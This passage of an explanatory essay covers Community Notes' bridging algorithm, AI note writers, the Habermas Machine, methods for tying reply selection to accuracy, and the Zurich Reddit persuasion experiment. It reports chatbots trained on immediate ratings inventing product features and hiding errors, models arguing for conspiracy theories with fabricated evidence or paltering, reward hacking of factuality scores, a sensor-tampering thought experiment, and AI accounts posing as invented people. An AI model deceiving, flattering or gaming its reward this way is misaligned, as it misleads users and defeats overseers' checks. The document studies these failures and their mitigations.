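The baseline μ reflects how favorable ratings are in general, and iᵤ reflects how generous the rater is. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on an axis of disagreement. Their product raises the prediction when both are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note's own term, iₙ, is the approval that the other terms don't explain. In the 2022 version, Twitter displayed a note if iₙ was at least 0.40.

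The system estimates the positions, along with the other terms, by finding the values that best reproduce the ratings, using no labels for which raters are left-wing or right-wing. Li and Bakker (2026) report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the resulting axis closely matches the political left and right.

Suppose left-leaning raters are at −1, right-leaning raters are at +1, and μ + iᵤ is 0.2 for everyone. A post gives a false unemployment figure. Note A calls the post's author a habitual liar, while note B gives the correct figure and links to official statistics.

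| | Helpful ratings from the left | Helpful ratings from the right | Helpful overall | Note's position, fₙ | Note's own term, iₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Note B | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |

For note A, the model predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for the left and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for the right, which matches the ratings. A simple vote would favor note A, but only note B's iₙ passes 0.40. In this example, iₙ is the average of the two sides' approval rates minus 0.2, so another thousand supporters on the left wouldn't raise note A's iₙ.

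If only left-leaning raters had seen note A, the ratings couldn't show whether its appeal was broad (iₙ) or partisan (fₙ), because any values with iₙ − fₙ = 0.8 would fit equally well. The model therefore penalizes values far from zero, five times as heavily for iₙ as for fₙ. With many ratings, the best fit is close to iₙ = 0.13 and fₙ = −0.67. The system thus treats support from one side as partisan until the other side also approves.

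### Accuracy and effects on belief

*Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. It also cites research showing that professional fact-checkers agree with the notes far more often than they disagree. The vaccine study covers only one subject, which has many authoritative sources, so notes about breaking news or party politics may be less accurate.

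To test how notes affect belief, Wojcik and colleagues randomly assigned Twitter users to see a potentially misleading tweet with or without a note. In April 2022, notes that the algorithm scored highly made people 26% less likely to agree with the tweet's main claim, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. But the notes had no clear effect on how accurate people said the tweet was. Wojcik and colleagues speculate that some people reject a specific claim but still feel that the tweet expresses a larger truth.

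In an earlier survey, notes chosen by the bridging method reduced agreement by 41%, compared with 22% for notes that at least 84% of raters had called helpful. But the researchers used this survey to pick the algorithm, so the winner's curse may have inflated the bridging method's result. The April survey didn't repeat the comparison, so the evidence that bridging informs people better than a simple vote is weaker than the evidence that notes change beliefs.

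Both surveys measured how much people's beliefs shifted, not whether they became more accurate. Contributors had called the tweets misleading, but the surveys didn't separately establish that the notes were right.

### Effects on sharing, and how often notes arrive late

In Twitter's randomized test, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, examined how notes affect a post's total spread. They followed 40,078 posts from 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. They compared each of the 6,757 posts that had a note displayed with similar posts that did not, weighted to match its growth before the note appeared.

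Notes reduced later reposts by 46.1% but total reposts by only 11.6%, because about three-quarters of the reposts expected without a note had already happened when the note appeared. The reductions depended heavily on how quickly notes appeared.

| Time from post to note | Fall in later reposts | Fall in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
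| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* used a different method on 237,180 posts and their reposts, and found a 61.2% reduction in spread after a note appeared. Neither study randomly assigned notes, but both found, as Twitter's test did, that people share a post less once it has a note.

Most misleading posts probably never get a displayed note. Only 16.9% of the posts in Slaughter and colleagues' study did, although every one had a proposed note. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, to fact-check in early 2026. Only 3.3% had a displayed note. The share was 7.0% among posts that Grok judged false and 1.6% among those it judged true. Half of the displayed notes appeared more than 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, which typically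 answered within a minute.

Grok's verdicts suggest that notes appear mainly on misleading posts, but that most misleading posts get no note. These verdicts are an imperfect standard, although a second AI model agreed with about four-fifths of the "true" and "false" ones in a sample.

X also never displays notes that defend a post as accurate, so the system doesn't currently help readers who wrongly doubt a true post. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the questioned posts, and raters marked them helpful more often than notes calling a post misleading (60.6% against 50.0% of ratings). Twitter stopped giving these notes a status in 2022, after raters often said the tweets didn't need them. X has since resumed rating them and says it plans to let them earn "helpful" status.

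### AI writers

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that propose notes. People still rate the notes, and X uses their ratings to choose which ones to display.

Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, left-leaning and centrist raters rated the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, but right-leaning raters rated them only about 0.01 higher. Raters praised the AI notes more often than the human notes for their sources and neutral language.

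But X displayed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this mainly to timing, because the AI could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, and later notes receive fewer ratings.

Critical raters marked AI and human notes "incorrect" about equally often (24.0% and 22.6%), so the AI notes' better ratings don't seem to come from fewer errors. These raters were more likely to call AI notes unnecessary than human ones, often because the program had taken a joke or an opinion literally. The labels record what raters believed, which may differ from what an independent fact-checker would find.

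SpaceXAI, which now runs Community Notes, also operates its own AI note writer. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that this writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones in June 2026. Two versions of Grok each research a post and draft up to three notes. A scorer trained on past ratings picks the best draft from each version, and other programs discard any that seem unlikely to be displayed. Once a note has been proposed, another program deletes it if it seems likely to fail, after as few as three ratings.

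Predictions of raters' approval therefore shape the notes before and during voting. SpaceXAI has also trained one of the two writing models on data about what people previously found helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed going further, by using reinforcement learning with the predicted iₙ as the reward.

Such training could improve sourcing and make notes less partisan. It could also teach a model to write notes that people on both sides accept without checking. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. The final vote is a weaker safeguard if the writer has learned to please the voters. SpaceXAI's writer has one check on evidence, a program that compares screenshots of the cited sources with the images in the post. But Miller and colleagues judge the notes by their ratings, reach and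 speed, so their results don't show whether training on ratings made the notes more or less accurate.

X also lets contributors correct an AI draft before it reaches the public. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,146 versions of these "collaborative notes." The AI was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context, and rarely adopted opinions about whether a post deserved a note. Ratings improved most when the AI accepted a challenge to the draft's main claim. But X displayed collaborative notes less often than notes written by people or AI alone, partly because too few people rated them.

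### The Habermas Machine

Community Notes chooses text for millions of readers. The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, does something similar for a small group discussing a political question. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it in experiments with 5,734 UK residents, usually in groups of five (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

Each participant privately writes an opinion. A language model drafts many group statements, and a reward model predicts how each participant would rank them. The system then simulates an election with the predicted rankings. The participants rank the leading statements themselves and criticize the winner, and the system uses their criticisms to write and select revised statements.

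The Habermas Machine's voting rule prevents similar drafts from splitting the vote, which matters because drafts from one model are often alike. Suppose three people favor a compromise that appears in three almost identical drafts, and two favor another statement. If only first choices counted and the three each chose a different version, the other statement would win with two votes, against one for each version of the compromise.

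Every member's ranking counts equally, so a majority can outvote a minority, whereas Community Notes selects for approval from both sides. In practice, minority opinions had about as much weight in the first statements as their share of the group, 29%, and their weight rose to 36% in the revised statements.

Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were trained participants, not professionals. Agreement within groups, measured as the gap between the percentages on each side of the question, rose by about eight points. Agreement didn't change in groups that only read one another's opinions. Another test with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population had similar results.

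None of these results measures factual accuracy. Outside raters found the system's statements clearer, more informative and less illogical than the mediators', but they didn't check the facts. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't fact-check and may turn ill-informed opinions into an ill-informed statement. Their test with 200 people also left out the expert testimony that a citizens' assembly normally hears. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) similarly describes the system as a way to find common ground among people who are already informed.

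### Errors that both sides share

Requiring both sides to agree catches errors that only one side makes. If each side would accept a certain kind of false note 30% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both accept it only 9% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, both still accept it 30% of the time.

Suppose a post correctly says that muscle can't turn into fat, and a note wrongly says it can. If 70% of raters on each side share the misconception, the note gets the same score as note B, 0.5, and appears under the post. More raters wouldn't help if they believed the same thing. The 2022 version could have made this worse, because it excluded people whose early ratings disagreed too often with the provisional result, possibly including those who knew the note was wrong.

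Wack and Warren's data give a rough idea of how often displayed notes may be wrong. About 150 posts that Grok judged true had a displayed note calling them misleading. More than a third of these notes concerned context or minor details, which leaves roughly 100 cases where the note and Grok may have contradicted each other. Grok could have been wrong in many of them.

Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a minimum level of accuracy. They suggest that ratings and community norms may encourage contributors to be accurate, and the vaccine study supports this for one subject. Tessler and colleagues say that other democratic processes share this weakness, and recommend using their system alongside safeguards such as expert testimony. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that a group statement can record what people disagree about. This could keep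 disputed claims out of the agreed text, but false claims that nobody disputes could still be included.

### True notes that one side rejects

Suppose a left-wing politician posts that she has never voted for a tax increase, and a note links to the official record showing that she has. If 90% of right-leaning raters and 20% of left-leaning raters call the note helpful, the average of the two rates is 55%. With the same baseline as before, iₙ is 0.35, so the note stays hidden even though it is true.

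Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that the system needs some agreement between parties and could fail on the most divisive topics, but they say it has produced good notes on contentious political and health topics. They chose a high bar because they considered showing a bad note worse than missing a good one. If the bar were lowered to 0.30, the system would display the note about the tax vote, but also note A, the partisan attack.

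In Wack and Warren's data, political notes seem less likely to be displayed. Among questioned posts with at least one proposed note, about 13% of those on politics and government had a displayed note, compared with 21% across all subjects and 34% for technology. Partisan rejection could explain part of this gap, but political notes may also be worse on average. The figure for sports was only 17%, so notes can fail for reasons that have little to do with party.

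## Ways to tie the choice to accuracy

An operator can let the listener's reaction influence the choice of reply without letting it override the truth. They can penalize agreement and dishonest tactics, require approval from opposing sides, discard false drafts before ranking, select less strongly, predict a different effect, or change the instructions the model follows when it drafts.

### Filtering before ranking

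With a filter, a factual checker checks every candidate, the system discards those that fail, and the scorer ranks the rest by predicted approval. In the business-plan example, one draft in ten falsely calls the plan excellent, and such drafts always get the highest approval scores. Suppose the checker passes every true draft and one false draft in five. Each draft then has a 2% chance of being both false and accepted. The system sends a false reply whenever a batch of n drafts contains at least one of these, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98^n.

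| Candidates (n) | False reply sent, ranking by approval | Filter, then ranking by approval | Filter, then random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 8% | 2.2% |
| 12 | 72% | 22% | 2.2% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 87% | 2.2% |

The filter helps a great deal with twelve candidates and much less with a hundred. Drafting more candidates gives the model more chances to write flattery that the checker misses, and ranking by approval then selects it. If the system picks at random among the accepted drafts, the share of false replies stays at 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2%, but it no longer favors more helpful or better-written replies.

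Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula for random choice. If s is the probability that a draft passes the check and a is the probability that it passes and is correct, the system sends a correct reply with probability

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n).

As n grows, this approaches a/s, the share of accepted drafts that are correct. That ceiling is low when the model is usually wrong. If only 10% of drafts are correct, the same checker accepts 28% of all drafts, and only 36% of those are correct. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that redrafting cannot remove this limit. They also found that when wrong answers are penalized, the best number of attempts is often below ten.

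Adding more checkers has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. On one set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight language models that Iyengar used as judges. A majority vote among judges can also increase the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This happens, for example, if voting raises the pass rate from 80% to 90% for correct answers and from 20% to 30% for wrong ones. Voting among real judges had this effect on the mathematics set but not on a set of graduate-level science questions.

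Iyengar's remedy is to measure the checker's errors on a small labeled sample and use them to choose the number of drafts and checks. Across several tasks, this came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule he tested fell at least 2.5 points short on at least one task.

### Adding accuracy to the score

A system can add points for accuracy to the approval score instead of filtering. A false reply can then still win if it is appealing enough. Suppose the flattering reply to the business plan has an approval score of 9, the honest one has 5, and passing the factual check adds 3 points. The flattering reply wins by 9 to 8. Raising the bonus to 5 points fixes this case, but a flattering draft that scored 11 would still win. A filter excludes any draft that the checker rejects, however high its approval score.

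A score for accuracy alone also has loopholes. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using an automatic fact-checker, which splits a reply into claims and searches the web for support for each one. They compared several rewards across six sets of questions.

| Reward | Claims with support | Supported claims per reply | Preferred to the original model's reply |
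|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The models with the best accuracy figures wrote worse answers. In an early experiment, a model asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes wrote that it had few details about him and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The relevance reward reduced this problem. It came from a language model that judged whether the new reply was better than the original model's, which is close to a score for predicted approval. A measure of appeal therefore helped keep the model from exploiting the measure of accuracy.

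In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used an all-or-nothing reward. A reply scores 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between it and documents from the web, and 0 otherwise. A reply with nineteen true claims and one false one would score 0.95 on a graded scale but 0 here, so adding true claims can't make up for a false one. This training reduced the rate of false claims in long answers by 39.3%. It also reduced wrong answers on two short-answer tests by 44.4% and 21.7%, as the model learned to reply "I don't know" instead of guessing. Its score on a general test of chat quality fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% for a graded reward. A reply can still score 1 by claiming almost nothing, but a KL penalty for moving away from the original model limits this.

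Such gains may not replicate. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained one model with five published methods, including the one from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, and found no substantial improvement from any of them. One method taught the model to give one-word answers. With the reward for accuracy and relevance, 36% of the model's biographies contained true but irrelevant claims, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. The replication of that method used only a tenth of the original training, so it doesn't refute the published result. The study also didn't test the all-or-nothing reward.

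Amatya and colleagues also tested the fact-checker by having two people label 300 claims. Where the two agreed, the checker was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A filter built on this checker would let few false claims through, but about a third of the claims it removed would have had support. True statements that are hard to look up would be the most likely to be wrongly removed.

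### Selecting less strongly

An operator can also keep the flawed score but rely on it less, most simply by reducing the number of drafts it chooses from. In the filtered example, going from twelve drafts to four lowers the chance of a false reply from 22% to 8%. Khalaf and colleagues offer a procedure, HedgeTune, for finding how strongly to select on an imperfect score to get the most benefit from it.

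Soft best-of-n picks a candidate at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots, choosing among 75 candidate actions each time. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. The better settings raised this by about 8–9 percentage points, while very soft selection lost most of the gain. No single setting was best for every kind of scoring error, and the paper calls the method a modest mitigation.

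A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of the model's replies, which makes any reply at most 1/q times as likely as before. If q is a quarter, flattery that appears in 10% of drafts reaches the user at most 40% of the time, and flattery that appears in 1% of drafts at most 4%. Best-of-n with a hundred candidates would send the rarer flattery 63% of the time. A quantilizer also works well after a filter. In the business-plan example, 2.2% of the accepted drafts are false, so choosing at random from the top quarter would send a false reply at most 8.7% of the time. But these limits depend on how often the model ordinarily produces bad replies, so they offer little protection when the model is often wrong.

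Regularized best-of-n penalizes replies that are too far from what the model would normally write. The reasoning is that a scorer is more likely to misjudge such replies. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that the performance of one such method does not decline as n grows. Yu and colleagues consider an earlier method of this kind too conservative, because it also blocks unusual replies that are better. Their alternative, "caution," trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical replies. When the prediction is poor, the draft is probably unusual, so the system lowers its score. With this method, accuracy kept rising on the school mathematics problems where it had fallen with ordinary best-of-n.

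These methods protect mainly against rare replies that the scorer overrates. They work less well against common false replies, such as flattery that appears in one draft out of ten, or a popular misconception that may appear in most drafts.

Another approach is to score each draft with an ensemble of reward models and use the lowest score. Like requiring approval from opposing sides, this helps only with errors the models don't share, and reward models trained on the same people's choices may all overrate the same replies. Iyengar's data on judges suggest that most models in an ensemble often overrate plausible falsehoods.

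### Rewarding the listener's accuracy

The methods so far limit the effect of a score that predicts approval. A developer can instead reward the model for leaving the listener with accurate beliefs, but the choice of measure matters when the model is unsure. Suppose a claim has a 60% chance of being true and the listener starts out 50% confident in it. By the measure of accuracy gain defined earlier, |p − t| − |q − t|, moving the listener to 60% gains 0.02 on average, but making the listener certain that the claim is true gains 0.10. A model trained on this measure would learn to overstate its confidence.

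A proper scoring rule removes this incentive because the expected score is highest when the listener's probability matches the true one. One such rule uses the logarithm of the probability the listener assigns to the correct answer. In the same example, a listener who assigns 60% scores −0.67 on average, while one who assigns 95% scores −1.23.

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with this rule. They first had it write many paragraphs on the same subject, and another model merged these into one that stated a confidence for each claim. If 90% of the paragraphs named the same band, for example, the merged paragraph expressed high confidence in that answer. They fine-tuned the model on these merged paragraphs, then trained it with reinforcement learning. The model wrote a paragraph, a simulated reader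 used it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related trivia question, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer.

Readers' confidence then matched their accuracy much better than with a model trained only to include correct answers, and the readers were right at least as often. This held for both human and simulated readers. With simulated readers, it also held for science questions and biographies, which weren't part of the training. A biography might say that the model was 75% confident about someone's employers and unsure where he was born.

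This reward can penalize a reply that misleads with true statements. A reader who saw only the supplement's recovery figures would wrongly forecast that it works, and the model would lose points. But the developer has to know the answer to each question, and a model could still mislead readers about anything the questions don't cover. Band and colleagues also told their readers to set aside what they already knew and rely on the text, which real readers don't do.

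### Asking for ratings after the consequences

Often nobody can check whether the listener's beliefs are true, but the listener later finds out how things went. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore collects ratings after the listener has seen the outcome. In its simulated shop, a chatbot can see the features of three products and the customer can't. When simulated customers rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, training taught it to claim features that the products lacked. Satisfaction rose while customers made worse purchases.

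In hindsight simulation, a language model simulates the customer's decision and what the customer then discovers, such as that a television lacks the promised resolution. The customer rates the chatbot only after this discovery. The chatbot can raise the customer's expectations, but its claims don't change what the simulated television can do, so exaggeration no longer improves its rating. Liang and colleagues argue that this works even if the simulation contains errors, as long as the chatbot's words don't influence them.

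They then tested both chatbots with 200 people across ten shopping scenarios. They measured satisfaction on a scale of 1 to 5 and scored the value of the decision as −1 for a product that failed the customer's requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating right after the chat | Rating after learning the outcome | Value of the decision | Regretted the purchase |
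|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned the outcome, so an A/B test that collected ratings at the end of each chat would not have shown the difference. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings also did somewhat better than the original model on separate tests of fabrication and sycophancy.

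Ratings are easier to tie to accuracy in a shop, because the customer soon learns whether the product has the feature. The effects of medical or career advice may take years to appear and have many causes. Some mistakes are never discovered. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so they couldn't have given a lower rating to a chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase. The booking chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulations learned to hide its errors in a similar way.

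### Giving no credit for changing the user

Hindsight also fails if the conversation changes the person who later gives the rating, as with the companion-app user who gave up on a friend. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes giving a system no credit for results that come from changing the user. The designers mark part of the situation, such as the user's preferences, as "delicate" and calculate the reward as if that part had developed as it would have under some default behavior.

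In the companion-app example, the honest reply led to 6 minutes on Monday and 6 on Tuesday, while the fabrication led to 4 and then 10. The extra minutes on Tuesday came entirely from the user's withdrawal from the friend. If the default is the honest reply, the calculation uses 6 minutes for Tuesday in both cases, the figure for a user who hasn't withdrawn. The fabrication's total then falls from 14 to 10, so the honest reply has the higher total, 12.

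It is difficult to estimate how a user would have changed under circumstances that never occurred. Experiments generally can't measure this without further assumptions, so the designer needs a model of how users change. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted default policy, assuming a natural rate of change, or holding the user's preferences fixed at their starting point. They tested all three in the recommender simulation from Krueger and colleagues' work on hidden incentives. Users' tastes drifted more slowly under each method, with no meaningful loss of accuracy in predicting clicks.

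The drift continued because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their tastes. Removing the incentive to change people is therefore enough only if people are stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, but they think stability is hard to prove.

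This method doesn't reward accuracy either. If the designers treat all of a user's beliefs as delicate, the system also gets no credit for correcting a false one. They would need to combine the method with a factual check or a reward for the listener's accuracy.

### Instructing the model to use only accurate claims

An operator can also instruct the model to keep the drafts themselves accurate. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested such an instruction in a study of 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and talked with a model that argued either for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false according to an automatic fact-check.

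The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. In the third, the researchers told the model to persuade using only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | False claims, arguing for | False claims, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
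| Standard, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Without the instruction, the model was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them. Adding the instruction takes almost no effort, and it reduced the model's ability to promote the theories by almost two-thirds while preserving most of its ability to argue against them.

Part of the drop came from the model changing sides. It failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, often because it started listing facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, it had 64% of its usual effect. By a rough calculation, this weaker effect explains somewhat more than half of the overall drop, and changing sides explains the rest.

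The model could still mislead people without lying, a practice known as paltering. It selected suggestive facts, left out context and placed true claims side by side to imply a false conclusion. Even in the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory rose by 5.1 points. A filter that checks the accuracy of each sentence separately would miss nearly all of this.

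A fourth experiment tested newer models with their normal safeguards and explicit permission to invent evidence. Three of the four models complied, but GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and usually argued against them, so belief fell by 14.0 points when it was supposed to rise.

| Model arguing for the theory | Change in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
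| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |

Of the three models, the one with the fewest false claims was the most persuasive, which fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that false claims don't seem to persuade better than true ones. GPT-5.2's behavior also matters because an operator who wants to mislead people won't add an instruction to be accurate, but a safeguard in the model still applies without one.

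Costello and colleagues didn't rank drafts by their predicted effect, so they didn't test whether the instruction still works under that kind of selection. It may not, because if a few drafts ignore the instruction and a scorer rates them as more persuasive, best-of-n will pick them. In the Old Bailey experiment, the benefit of forbidding dishonest tactics in the prompt faded once training rewarded belief shift. An instruction therefore probably works best together with a filter or a penalty.

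### Whether a truth scorer learns the truth

Filters, accuracy rewards and penalties all need a way to distinguish true replies from false ones. If they use a model trained on people's labels, the model may learn those people's misconceptions, and selecting for truth would then favor some false replies that people expect to hear.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a harder problem, which remains even if every label is correct. They imagine an AI system that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and plans actions whose predicted readings look good. Some actions would make the cameras show a good result whatever really happened. The system may represent that someone has tampered with the camera, but the people watching the screen can't see the tampering.

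Suppose the cameras guard a diamond, and developers train a second program, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on situations simple enough for people to label correctly. At least two kinds of reporter would get every training question right. A direct translator reads the answer from the system's internal representation of the world. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. The two disagree only when a person would be wrong, as when a thief has put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera. People can't correctly label those cases, so the training data contains none of them, and more data of the same kind doesn't help.

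The same ambiguity applies to a truth scorer for chatbot replies, which could learn either to compare a claim with what the model knows or to predict which claims a careful labeler would accept. The two scorers would do equally well on a test set marked by labelers, but strong selection by the second would favor the false claims that a careful labeler is least able to detect.

Changing the training to rule out the human simulator has proved difficult. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict, since a human simulator would ignore much of the system's information. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a human simulator could use the system's internal state as a source of random numbers, pick one of the situations consistent with the video, and answer as if it were real. Its answers would be hard to predict but wouldn't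 show what had happened.

These arguments show only that ordinary training could produce a human simulator. The center wants methods that would work even in the worst case, so it rejects a proposal over one conceivable failure. In practice, a direct translator might be easier to learn, but a developer can't tell which of the two they have from its accuracy on labeled questions.

Answers that a machine can check avoid much of this problem, because the label doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Tests check whether a program gives the right output, and a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. But people still use judgment when they write the tests or state the theorem. Stroebl and colleagues' limit on redrafting comes from incorrect programs that passed tests covering too few cases. A proof can also be valid for a formal statement that doesn't quite match the original question.

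Checking against documents is a weaker safeguard, since people wrote the documents. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, the measured accuracy of the same longer answers fell by about twenty points. Real outcomes, as in the simulated shop, depend less on opinion, but someone still has to observe them. If the system can influence that observation, the same problem arises as in the camera example.

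Many questions are only partly checkable. For the business plan, a program can verify the sums and a search can confirm the rent. No checker can look up whether enough customers will pay the planned price, so the scorer has to rely on people's judgment for that part of the reply until the sales figures come in.

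## When selecting for effect becomes manipulation

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran a persuasion system on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's mind, even partly, the poster awards it a delta (∆). Some of the system's arguments may have been good, but the posters didn't know that a machine had written them, or that another machine had picked each one from sixteen drafts.

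### Sixteen drafts and a knockout tournament

The researchers described the system in a 2025 summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* They excluded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each of the rest to one of three versions of the system. The generic version saw only the post. The personalized version also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The community-aligned version was a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.

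Each version drafted 16 candidate replies. A language model compared them in pairs in a four-round knockout tournament, and a semi-automated account posted the winner. A perfectly consistent model would pick the same winner as best-of-16, but inconsistent comparisons weaken the selection. For example, if the best candidate beats any other 80% of the time, it wins the tournament only 41% of the time.

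| Version | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Personalized | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The AI figures come from 478 of the 1,061 posts the system commented on, because the researchers dropped every post that had since disappeared from the forum. If people who weren't persuaded were more likely to delete their posts, the figures overstate the system's success. The human average is also easy to beat, because it includes careless comments. Still, the generic version placed in the 96th percentile even among experts, who were active members with at least 30 earlier deltas.

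All three versions used the tournament, so its contribution is unknown, and the models might have done nearly as well with their first drafts. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, reranking added less than a point to the persuasive effect of commercial models. The community-aligned version did worst even though it had learned from successful comments, but this doesn't show how much the tournament helped either. Its drafts all came from one model, while the other versions drew on three, so the judge may have had less variety to choose from. The researchers' summary also leaves out the judge's criterion, which was probably persuasiveness.

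### Invented people and the backlash

Some of the accounts invented life stories. One claimed to be a male survivor of sexual assault, and another argued against a ban on paid surrogacy while claiming to have worked as a surrogate mother, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Others posed as a trauma counselor and as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A researcher had read and approved every comment before it went up. The researchers also told the models, falsely, that the users had given informed consent.

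The researchers told the forum's moderators only after they had finished collecting data. The moderators informed the members in April 2025 and called the experiment psychological manipulation. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell University, argued that it had harmed the forum because members might no longer trust that they were talking to people.

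The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but defended the study. They said that people on the forum ask for arguments against their views, that disclosure would have made the experiment unworkable, and that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators replied that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't agreed.

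The university's ethics commission warned the lead researcher but considered the risks minimal and saw no reason to block publication. Reddit's chief legal officer then announced legal action. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the researchers decided not to publish and the university promised stricter reviews.

People objected to the experiment's lack of consent, hidden use of AI, invented identities and targeting of individuals. Among these objections, it is easy to overlook the selection of replies for their effect. If the accounts had been labelled as AI and had told no lies, posting the most persuasive of sixteen drafts might still have counted as manipulation, depending on the definition.

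### Four accounts of manipulation

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, objects to the common starting point of placing manipulation on a scale between rational persuasion and coercion, because too much else falls between the two. He borrows the philosopher Robert Noggle's example of someone dressing up for a job interview. The applicant is neither arguing nor threatening, but doesn't seem to be manipulating anyone.

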